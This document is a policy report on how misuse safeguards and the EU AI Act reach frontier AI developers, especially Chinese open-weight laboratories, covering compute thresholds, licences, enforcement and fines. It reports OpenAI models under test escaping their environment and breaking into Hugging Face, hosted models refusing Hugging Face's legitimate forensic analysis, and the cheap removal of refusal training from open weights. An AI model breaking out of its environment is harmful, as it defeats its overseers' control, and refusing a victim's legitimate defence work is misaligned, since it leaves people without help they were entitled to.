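# Frontier AI developers beyond the reach of misuse-safeguard rules

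## Which developers the rules miss, and why it matters

Misuse safeguards keep an AI model from helping people do serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon. Developers monitor what users ask for, ban accounts, limit who gets access to the strongest systems and train models to refuse dangerous requests. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws meant to make developers of the most capable models take such precautions. The United Kingdom relies mostly on voluntary cooperation.

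These rules firmly bind some frontier developers (companies that train models near the limit of current capability) but barely bind others. They are weakest for Chinese laboratories and for developers abroad that publish their models for anyone to download. How much this matters depends on where the safeguards are and who can remove them.

### One request, two kinds of model

Suppose an intruder has bought a stolen password to a company's network and wants a model to write the code for the rest of the break-in.

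The intruder might try a hosted model, which users reach only through a service, such as an app or a programming interface (API), run by the developer or another company. The request goes to a computer the intruder does not control, and the developer has trained the model to decline it. If the intruder disguises the request as homework, separate software that scans conversations may still flag it, and staff can read the log, close the account and look for the same pattern elsewhere. The developer can also keep its best hacking model off the public service. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, mentions two such programmes: Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which give selected security firms and researchers access to advanced models so that they can find bugs in widely used software. Any of these measures can fail, but the developer can quickly repair it.

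The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, has published its weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model. The intruder downloads the files and types the same request. The request never leaves the intruder's machine, so the developer has no log to read and no account to close. Refusal training is the only safeguard included in the files, and the intruder can remove it by changing the weights. Uren points to research from May 2026 in which people did this quickly and easily. The developer also cannot take the model back. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) observes that the owner of a downloaded copy can duplicate it and keep it forever.

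In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models with their safeguards switched off when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public library of AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, which had left more than 17,000 recorded events, full of real attack commands and exploit code. According to Uren, the hosted frontier models blocked the work because their developers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the same material through GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware, and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. The hosted models' safeguards hindered a victim's legitimate defence, while an attacker could have used GLM 5.2 in the same way Hugging Face did.

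### The developers

Most of what follows concerns twelve companies. The table shows whether anyone could download each company's leading model in late 2026 or whether it was available only through an API, as Claude and GPT are. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) makes the same distinction.

| Developer | Based in | Leading model or family | Hosted or open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hosted |
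| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Hosted |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Hosted |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder; Muse Spark Open | Probably hosted; open-weight |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | United States | Grok | Hosted |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Open-weight planned; weights not yet out in mid-October |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 | Open-weight |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight |
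| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Mostly open-weight |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Open-weight |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M | Open-weight |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan Hy4 | Open-weight |

A developer's country is closely, though not perfectly, linked to whether it releases open-weight models. Meta is hard to classify. It announced Muse Wonder, a line of models for running software agents, on 12 October 2026, and three days later published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as the best American open-weight model. Amazon released the weights of Ergo less than seven weeks later, on 1 December, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks Ergo as the best American open-weight model and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best from any country. Before that autumn,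 the West had few strong open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without Muse Spark Open and a first model from the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give weights away. A model with published weights can spread far beyond its developer's own computers, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Openness also wins over wary foreign users. Uren quotes a Z.ai director as saying that it was necessary "right now for people to use our models." Moonshot still restricts the largest hosting businesses. According to Sharma, the K3 licence requires them to negotiate a separate agreement.

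A regulator can still visit the offices of an American developer that publishes weights, and can demand tests and precautions before release. After release, neither the regulator nor the developer can do much about the copies.

### How widely people outside China use Chinese models

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers send requests to models from dozens of laboratories through one connection. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July 2026, Chinese models handled 58% of the tokens (small chunks of text) that American firms processed there. This is the most useful single figure because it covers only American customers, while most other statistics also include Chinese users.

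The count covers Chinese models, not strictly open-weight ones, but the two overlap heavily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) classed eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August as open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The Chinese share has not obviously fallen since. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models alone processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, about 53%, in the week to 22 November, though that total includes customers worldwide.

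OpenRouter's customers are not a representative sample of AI users worldwide. Its count leaves out requests made directly to a developer's own service or through big cloud platforms and consumer apps. It also overrepresents cheap models doing repetitive work. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average request from an automated agent in October ran to 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for one from a person, and that closed models still took nearly three-quarters of customers' spending. The more serious omission for studying misuse is models that people run on their own machines, which is where a careful misuser would be.

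Download counts don't fill that gap, because they don't show where the downloaders live, and one company's automated systems can fetch the same file thousands of times. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, and Hugging Face (2026) put Chinese models' share of downloads from its library at 41% over a year. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combined downloads with other measures, including the number of models derived from each original and the share of hosted traffic. It found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. The exact share is uncertain, but all these measures indicate heavy use.

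### Legal reach and practical reach

Legal reach means that a rule applies to a developer on paper, and practical reach means that a regulator can make that developer comply. A developer can escape a safeguard rule in three ways, which call for different remedies.

Misuse-safeguard laws apply only to developers that meet certain conditions, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, the developer's revenue, or a connection to the territory, such as offering the model to people there. A company that does not meet a required condition has no obligations under the law, however capable its model is. A small laboratory that gets strong results from modest computing can fall outside the law by accident. Legislators can close such a gap by redrafting the law.

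In other cases the rule applies in full, but nobody can enforce it. A developer might meet every trigger in a European law yet have no office, staff or bank account in Europe. The regulator could send letters and announce a fine, but it may have almost no practical power over the developer. Better drafting would not help, because the regulator controls nothing that the developer owns or wants.

A developer may also fall outside the rules because it has left the market. It either blocks users who appear to be in the territory (geoblocking) or never offers its newest model there. It then breaks no rule, and a stricter law may only encourage other developers to leave. A developer's withdrawal does little to protect the people the law was meant for, since an attacker can target a hospital in Lyon from a city where the model is sold. If the developer has published the model's weights anywhere,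 people in the territory will be able to get them too.

The same company can be in different positions in different places, obeying one government, ignoring a second and avoiding a third.

### The weakest-link argument

Someone who has decided to do harm can choose the least guarded model that is capable enough for the job. How much safeguards hinder that person therefore depends on that model, not on the industry average. If eleven developers install excellent safeguards and the twelfth has a sufficiently capable model with none, a determined misuser can use the twelfth and face no safeguards.

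Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, applies this reasoning to Chinese open-weight models, which he considers more willing to answer dangerous questions and easier to trick. He has at least one example from real attacks, in which Google's threat analysts found malware that queried Qwen models for new code during an intrusion. His refusal figures are now weaker evidence because they come from tests of DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025. Uren reaches a similar conclusion without relying on nationality, arguing that capable open-weight models keep being released and their safeguards are easy to remove, so somebody will remove them. That argument seems stronger, since it would hold even if every Chinese laboratory trained its models as cautiously as Anthropic does.

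The argument holds only if the unguarded model is good enough for the task, and for the hardest tasks it may not be. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed one by about three months on Raschka's measure. Until a downloadable model can do a task, the safeguards that matter are those on hosted models, along with the rules behind them. Defenders can use that time to find and patch vulnerabilities. In July the team behind Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, and Uren thinks AI tools probably found them. An attacker who later gets a comparable model can't exploit those vulnerabilities on systems that administrators have already patched.

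But the lead is temporary and varies by skill. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. That benchmark tests work at a computer's command line, which resembles hacking more than the tasks in most benchmarks do. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on finding several facts buried in a very long text, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. Developers ran most of the coding and agent tests themselves, so a half-point difference means little. Still, an overall lag of three months could be much shorter for the skill an attacker needs.

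Hardware is another obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even when compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. A misuser with less equipment has to use a weaker model. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of capability tests, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Computing costs affect legitimate users too. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named anything else.

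The hardware barrier is getting lower. Meta says that Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. People can also rent access to a model instead of buying a machine. OpenRouter listed 131 companies that run models for customers, up from 78 a year before, and automated users there paid an average of 12 cents per million tokens in early November. Renting brings back some of the oversight that misusers hope to avoid, because the company running the model can watch requests and has a business address. The cost of hardware therefore pushes some misusers towards companies that a government may be able to reach, even when the original developer is out of reach.

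Many wrongdoers also never shop around for a model. Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers, got into more than 100 networks and collected over $100 million in ransoms, by the US Justice Department's count. One of its common tactics was to phone a company's IT help desk and talk the staff into resetting a login. This is evidence of how criminals choose methods, not models, but it suggests that many use whatever is easiest to get. A refusal from a popular chatbot, or a small inconvenience in finding an alternative, may be enough to stop them. Fedasiuk relies on a similar idea when he says that a criminal's ability to buy an attack tool on a dark-web forum is no reason for Google or Amazon to host it. But such simple tactics won't produce a pathogen, and people who plan harm on that scale have good reason to look for the least guarded model that can help them.

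## How the EU AI Act applies to developers outside Europe

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to a company in Beijing on the same terms as to one in Paris if the company has put a model on the EU market (Article 2). Chinese companies could have learned this from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, where Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, wrote that the Act covers providers outside the EU if they supply Europe.

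The Act's rules for models, as opposed to finished products, have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer's duties depend on several legal conditions, and the duties concerning misuse depend on the last of these. The Act can therefore cover a developer but require little more than documentation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each condition. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission enforces these obligations through its AI Office, and it has committed to following the guidelines' interpretation when it does.

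### What counts as a general-purpose model

The rules cover general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Because that definition is vague, the European Commission uses a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, typically takes about that much compute.

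The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess stays outside the rules even if its training used 10^24 FLOP. An unusually versatile model can fall under them with less than 10^23. Neither exception exempts frontier developers. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2, from mid-2025, took roughly thirty times the threshold.

### Placing a model on the EU market

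A model reaches the EU market when someone first supplies it there for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, even if they don't charge for it. Any one of the routes the European Commission lists is enough, including an API, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app in an app store, a cloud service or an upload to a public repository for download.

Moonshot used several of these routes for Kimi K3. According to SemiAnalysis, the company made the model available on its website, in its coding tool and through its API on 16 July 2026, and promised the weights by 27 July. If people in the EU could use any of those services on the first day, K3 was on the EU market before anyone could download its weights.

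A university or a hobbyist might be able to argue that releasing a model is not "commercial activity". A company that sells access to the same model it gives away would struggle to make that argument. It is less clear how much European access a website needs before it counts as supplying the EU market. The Commission's examples set no minimum number of users, and the Commission refers to the EU's general guide to product law and to case-by-case assessment. A developer can also try to exclude the EU market altogether, which a later section examines.

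The Act can also apply to models kept in-house. The Commission treats internal use as covered if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are out of scope.

### Who counts as the provider

The Act places its duties on the provider, meaning the person or company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. If Z.ai uploads weights to Hugging Face, the provider is Z.ai, not Hugging Face. Selling the model first to a customer outside Europe does not change who the provider is. If a firm in Singapore builds Z.ai's model into an app and sells the app in Germany, the European Commission would treat the model as having reached the EU market and would normally treat Z.ai as its provider.

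For finished AI systems, the Act also gives duties to importers, distributors and organisations that use them, but its rules for models have no such roles. For example, the European Commission says that an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not a provider and does not have to check whether the model complies. If a foreign developer ignores the Act, the AI Office therefore usually has no European company to hold responsible instead.

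### The systemic-risk line

The Act's misuse duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's class for the most capable models. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models." The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

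The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute themselves before the main training run starts. It also expects them to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, which can be well before release. The Commission allows the estimate to be off by up to 30%.

A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can still argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The standard rises as the field advances, so the argument becomes easier over time for a given amount of compute. But the provider bears the burden of proof and has to meet its duties while the Commission decides. It also cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still has the underlying risk. Advertising near-frontier results would also weaken a laboratory's argument. For example,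 the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a score of 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some capable models will fall below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission does not expect their developers to notify it or to meet the safety and security duties unless it designates the model as having systemic risk. It can do so, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if it judges that the model matches the leading ones in capability or impact. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months.

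The rules for counting training compute also affect which models exceed the threshold. The total includes pre-training (the main run, which builds a model's general abilities), later fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety tests and exploratory experiments. In distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, it also excludes the compute used to train the "parent" model. A laboratory that trains on answers from Claude would count the compute that produced those answers, but not the compute Anthropic used to train Claude.

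The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is even partly right, training compute understates how capable some Chinese models are, and the Commission would need to use designation to cover them.

The thresholds appear not to have changed in 2026. In May the EU adopted amendments to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the amendments set later deadlines for high-risk systems and added some prohibitions, but mentions no new compute threshold. Gao describes the same changes. In April 2026 the European Commission was still using both the 10^23 and 10^25 thresholds and referring developers to the 2025 guidelines. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself through a delegated act,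 without another amendment.

### Where Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 fall

Outsiders can often estimate training compute even when a developer publishes no total. The European Commission gives this approximation for large language models of the standard, "dense" kind:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Moonshot's Kimi models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small share of the model's parameters to process each token. The estimates below therefore count only these active parameters. This fits the Commission's broader method, which counts the operations performed in training. Counting all the parameters would inflate the figure for Kimi K2 more than thirtyfold.

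K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025). That gives:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold, though the true total is higher. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the use of synthetic data, and the compute used to generate that data counts toward the total unless the data are public. Compute used for fine-tuning counts too. But K2 would cross the threshold only if these additions came to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute used in the main training run.

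Moonshot also has more time to bring K2 into compliance. It released the model in July 2025, just before the rules began to apply, and providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027. A later release can sometimes share that deadline because the European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one pre-training run as the same model, whatever its name. The compute used to train those versions also adds up, so a developer that keeps training an old model may eventually cross the 10^25 threshold.

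Kimi K3 is a closer case. Moonshot AI's model card lists 104 billion active parameters but not the number of training tokens, so any estimate of the model's training compute has to be a range.

| Assumed training tokens | Estimated compute of K3's main run | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Just below the line |
| 16 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | On the line |
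| 25 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |
| 36 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |

The last row is plausible, since two of the small models in the Commission's worked examples were trained on 36 trillion tokens. Even in the first row, fine-tuning and synthetic data would need to add only 3 or 4% to reach the threshold. K3 is therefore probably a model with systemic risk, but the public evidence does not prove it. Moonshot could settle the question from its own records by multiplying together the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and their average utilisation. Outsiders face similar uncertainty about other Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, needed several assumptions to estimate what MiniMax and Z.ai spent on their final training runs.

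A successor to K3 could easily fall below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot reports that K3's design and training methods improved scaling efficiency about 2.5 times over K2. If it managed the same improvement again, it could build a model as capable as K3 with less compute than the threshold, on any of the assumptions in the table. Raising the threshold could also exclude K3 itself. At 10^26 FLOP, K3 would exceed it only if Moonshot had trained it on about 160 trillion tokens.

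### Which duties concern misuse

Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models of any size and mostly require paperwork. Articles 52 and 55 add duties for models with systemic risk. The table shows how each duty relates to misuse and whether the Act waives it for open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold.

| Duty | Article | Relation to misuse | Waived for open source below the line? |
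|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | 53 | Paperwork | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | 53 | Paperwork | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | 53 | None | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | None | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | 54 | Paperwork, but gives the regulator a contact | Yes |
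| Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | 52 | Paperwork, but alerts the regulator | Does not apply |
| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | 55 | Direct | Does not apply |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55 | Direct | Does not apply |
| Track and report serious incidents | 55 | Direct, after something has gone wrong | Does not apply |
| Protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion | 55 | Keeps the weights from misusers | Does not apply |

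Adversarial tests are attempts to make a model misbehave, for instance by disguising a request for code for a cyberattack. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable, large-scale harm to public health, safety and security, which is broad enough to cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. Article 55 does not prescribe particular safeguards, so a provider could monitor its users, restrict access or train the model to refuse harmful requests, as long as the result is adequate.

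Providers can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. Those that use another method have to explain to the AI Office why it is good enough.

Several of these duties make much more sense for hosted models than for downloadable ones. The European Commission expects providers to keep assessing and mitigating risks for as long as a model is in use, which Moonshot can do on its own API but not for downloaded copies of K3. Moonshot will hear about a serious incident involving a downloaded copy only if someone reports it. Protecting the weights against theft also achieves little once anyone can download them.

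An open-weight developer has to do most of the useful work of preventing misuse before release. It can test the model, remove dangerous knowledge if it knows how, or decide not to publish the weights. The guidelines do not forbid a company from publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk, but the company has to justify the release in its risk assessment. The AI Office then has to judge whether that assessment is credible.

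### The open-source exemption and Chinese licences

Under the exemption, developers of open models do not have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. According to the European Commission, this is because open models help research and innovation and are already fairly transparent. The duties on training data and copyright remain because openness reveals less about those areas.

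To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A model with systemic risk does not qualify, whatever its licence, so its developer must meet every duty, including appointing a representative before placing the model on the EU market.

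A developer can take some precautions against misuse without losing the exemption. It may check the identity of people who download the model, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also include safety restrictions in the licence if they are proportionate to a serious risk. Commercial restrictions are much more likely to disqualify the developer.

DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models have come with permissive MIT or Apache 2.0 licences over the past two years, according to the Old Zhang's AI Learning blog post *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* Those licences meet the Act's test. A developer can sell access through its own API and keep the exemption, because users can get the weights for free. It would lose the exemption if its paid service were the only way to get the model.

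Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 is slightly more restrictive. It requires a company to display the name "Kimi K2" in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. K2 probably still qualifies, because the Commission accepts conditions that only require credit to the original developer. There is a little doubt because the Commission rejects usage restrictions that start at a certain number of users, but the example it gives is a requirement to obtain a further licence, not to display a name.

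K3's licence goes further. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause requiring a hosting company to have a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group has revenue above $20 million over twelve months. This seems to disqualify K3 from the exemption, because the Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes both scale limits that trigger extra licensing and separate commercial licences for particular uses. The clause will never affect most people who download K3, but the licence has to give the required rights to everyone. Moonshot doesn't seem to be relying on the open-source label anyway, since Willison notes that it consistently calls K3 "open weight" and not "open source."

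Revenue sharing is another obstacle to qualifying for the Act's open-source exemption. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT cites an August 2026 Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements, and that Alibaba was preparing similar terms for Qwen3.8 Max. The Commission counts a model as monetised if users above a certain scale must pay, even if it is free for others. MiniMax's licence for M2.7 does not qualify because, according to the blog, it bans commercial use without written permission.

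More Chinese models may lose the exemption in this way. The House Homeland Security Committee believes the "monetization phase" of China's open-weight strategy has begun. But the effect on misuse is small. If K3 was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it is not exempt under any licence. If it was trained with less, its licence means Moonshot must write documentation and appoint a European representative, but Moonshot still does not have to test for dangerous capabilities or reduce the risks. A representative would at least give the AI Office someone in Europe to contact.

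### When someone else changes the model

The Act does not specify when someone who fine-tunes a published model, for instance to remove its refusals, becomes the provider of the modified version. The European Commission considers them the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

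Take a model whose training took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The line for a modifier is then 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk in the first place. Now suppose that the model has 104 billion active parameters, like K3, and that someone uses 10 million tokens of examples to train it out of refusing. By the formula above, this takes:

6 × (104 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^18 FLOP

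That is about one three-millionth of the threshold. The person who altered the model does not become a provider under this test, even if they publish the altered weights, so they have no duty to notify the Commission, test the altered model or reduce its risks.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The fine-tune in the example would still be more than 500,000 times too small to meet it.

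It made sense for the Commission to set the threshold high, because companies constantly adapt models for harmless purposes and should not each be treated as frontier developers. For example, the American company Applied Compute lets customers retrain the whole of K3, and *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes using that service to build a coding agent. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold as a way to spare most such work from the duties of providers. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that, while the Commission was still drafting the guidelines, the AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties.

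The one-third threshold is a weak test for safeguard removal because it measures training compute, and removing safeguards takes very little. Since the threshold is only an indicator, a regulator might rely on the broader wording and argue that a model that has stopped refusing to help with attacks carries a significantly different systemic risk. But that argument fits badly with the Commission's position that good safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk class, because the risk lies in its capabilities. A modifier can reply that removing safeguards therefore did not change the risk in the legal sense either. Until a court rules, people who make small modifications have good reason to think they are outside the model rules, though they may still have duties under the separate rules for AI systems if they build the altered model into a product.

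Responsibility for the risk therefore stays with the original developer. The Commission defends the one-third threshold partly by arguing that developers cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that developers should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the cheap and well-known removal of refusals. On that reading, if K3's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot should have assessed before release what the model could do without its refusals and considered this when deciding whether to publish the weights.

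## Enforcing EU rules against a company with no European presence

If K3 is a model with systemic risk, and Moonshot published its weights without assessing what it could do once somebody removed its refusals, Moonshot may have broken the AI Act. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so national regulators could not take over the case.

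The office gained its formal powers on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. It can demand information, test a model, require that the model be changed or withdrawn, and fine the developer. These powers apply wherever the developer is based, but one with no staff, property or representative in Europe may not respond.

### Talks before orders

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discuss with a developer how it assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office has held them since 2025 and uses its formal powers when they are not enough.

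Even developers with a lot of business in Europe have been slow to share information. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger companies hesitated to provide it, including a summary of training data that the Act already required. A Chinese laboratory can join a video call with EU officials as easily as an American one, and might want to if it hopes to sell to European businesses. But it faces no penalty merely for declining.

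### Information requests

Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Many open-source developers are exempt from keeping this documentation, but they must still answer requests for other information.

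According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered letter with a further request, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that too.

The Commission first has to get its letter to the provider. If the provider has an EU representative, a service some firms offer to AI developers, the Commission has a European address to write to. Otherwise, it has to write to the provider abroad. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, provides for documents to be sent to and from the Commission digitally. It explains when the Commission counts as having received a company's documents, but not when a company counts as having received the Commission's. It has no special rules for companies outside the EU.

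A laboratory could use this gap to delay enforcement, but probably not to escape it. In 1973 the EU's Court of Justice held that Continental Can, an American packaging company, could not undo a Commission decision by refusing to read it. If the Commission can show that its message reached the laboratory, it can probably proceed.

Without Moonshot's records, though, the Commission could only estimate whether K3's training compute passed 10^25 FLOP. It could instead designate K3 on the basis of its capabilities, but it would still not know which safety tests Moonshot had run.

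The Commission also could not inspect the company on site. The law firm Orrick (2024) concluded that the Act gives the Commission no direct power to inspect model developers or interview their staff, unlike the EU's law on online platforms. But *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations. This disagreement makes no difference to a company whose staff and offices are all in China.

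### Evaluations

Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) says it can do this when a provider's information is insufficient or when the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The procedural regulation allows the Commission to ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, at every level the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

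If a developer that keeps its model on its own servers refuses to cooperate, outside testers can see only what an ordinary customer account shows them, and the developer can close the account. An open-weight developer has already published most of what testers need. The AI Office can download much the same K3 files a misuser would use, run the model on rented hardware, remove its refusals and see how much it helps with a cyberattack.

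Such tests could support the next legal step under Article 93, which lets the Commission require a provider to reduce risks when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission could therefore build much of its case against an open-weight laboratory without the laboratory's help, although the tests would not show how Moonshot trained the model or monitors its own API.

### Withdrawing a model that people have already copied

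The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider meet its paperwork duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine. In talks before a request, a provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving American models, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the harshest of these measures. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models," according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The procedural regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, it can order a provider to keep a model off the market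 on prima facie evidence of an infringement.

These orders go to the provider, so their effect depends on what the provider controls. Moonshot could stop serving Europeans through its API within a day, and it could delete K3's official download page, but it could not recall copies people already have.

Withdrawal would still do some good if the laboratory complied. Casual users would find the model less easily, European companies might hesitate to build on it, and the laboratory might stop offering later versions in Europe. If the laboratory refused, the Commission would have to turn to the companies that distribute the model, but Article 93 gives it no power over them. Data-protection regulators have faced a similar problem with DeepSeek, and Berlin's regulator asked Apple and Google to remove its app.

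### The size of a fine and the difficulty of collecting it

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets one maximum for all the relevant offences, including breaking the Act's duties, leaving a request unanswered, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a required measure. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

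maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × turnover and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, and it takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

| Yearly turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
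| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |

A laboratory with a turnover of €200 million therefore faces a fine of up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The fine might be much lower, since it has to be proportionate. The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

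Collecting a fine is harder. National courts in the EU can enforce a Commission fine, so a French court could seize a laboratory's French bank account, or perhaps money that French customers owe it. Only a Chinese court could seize an account in Beijing, and courts do not normally collect another government's regulatory penalties. The procedural regulation mentions steps by the Commission or a member state to enforce payment, but no arrangement with any country outside the EU. The Commission could not make the laboratory's European representative pay either, because Article 101 applies only to providers.

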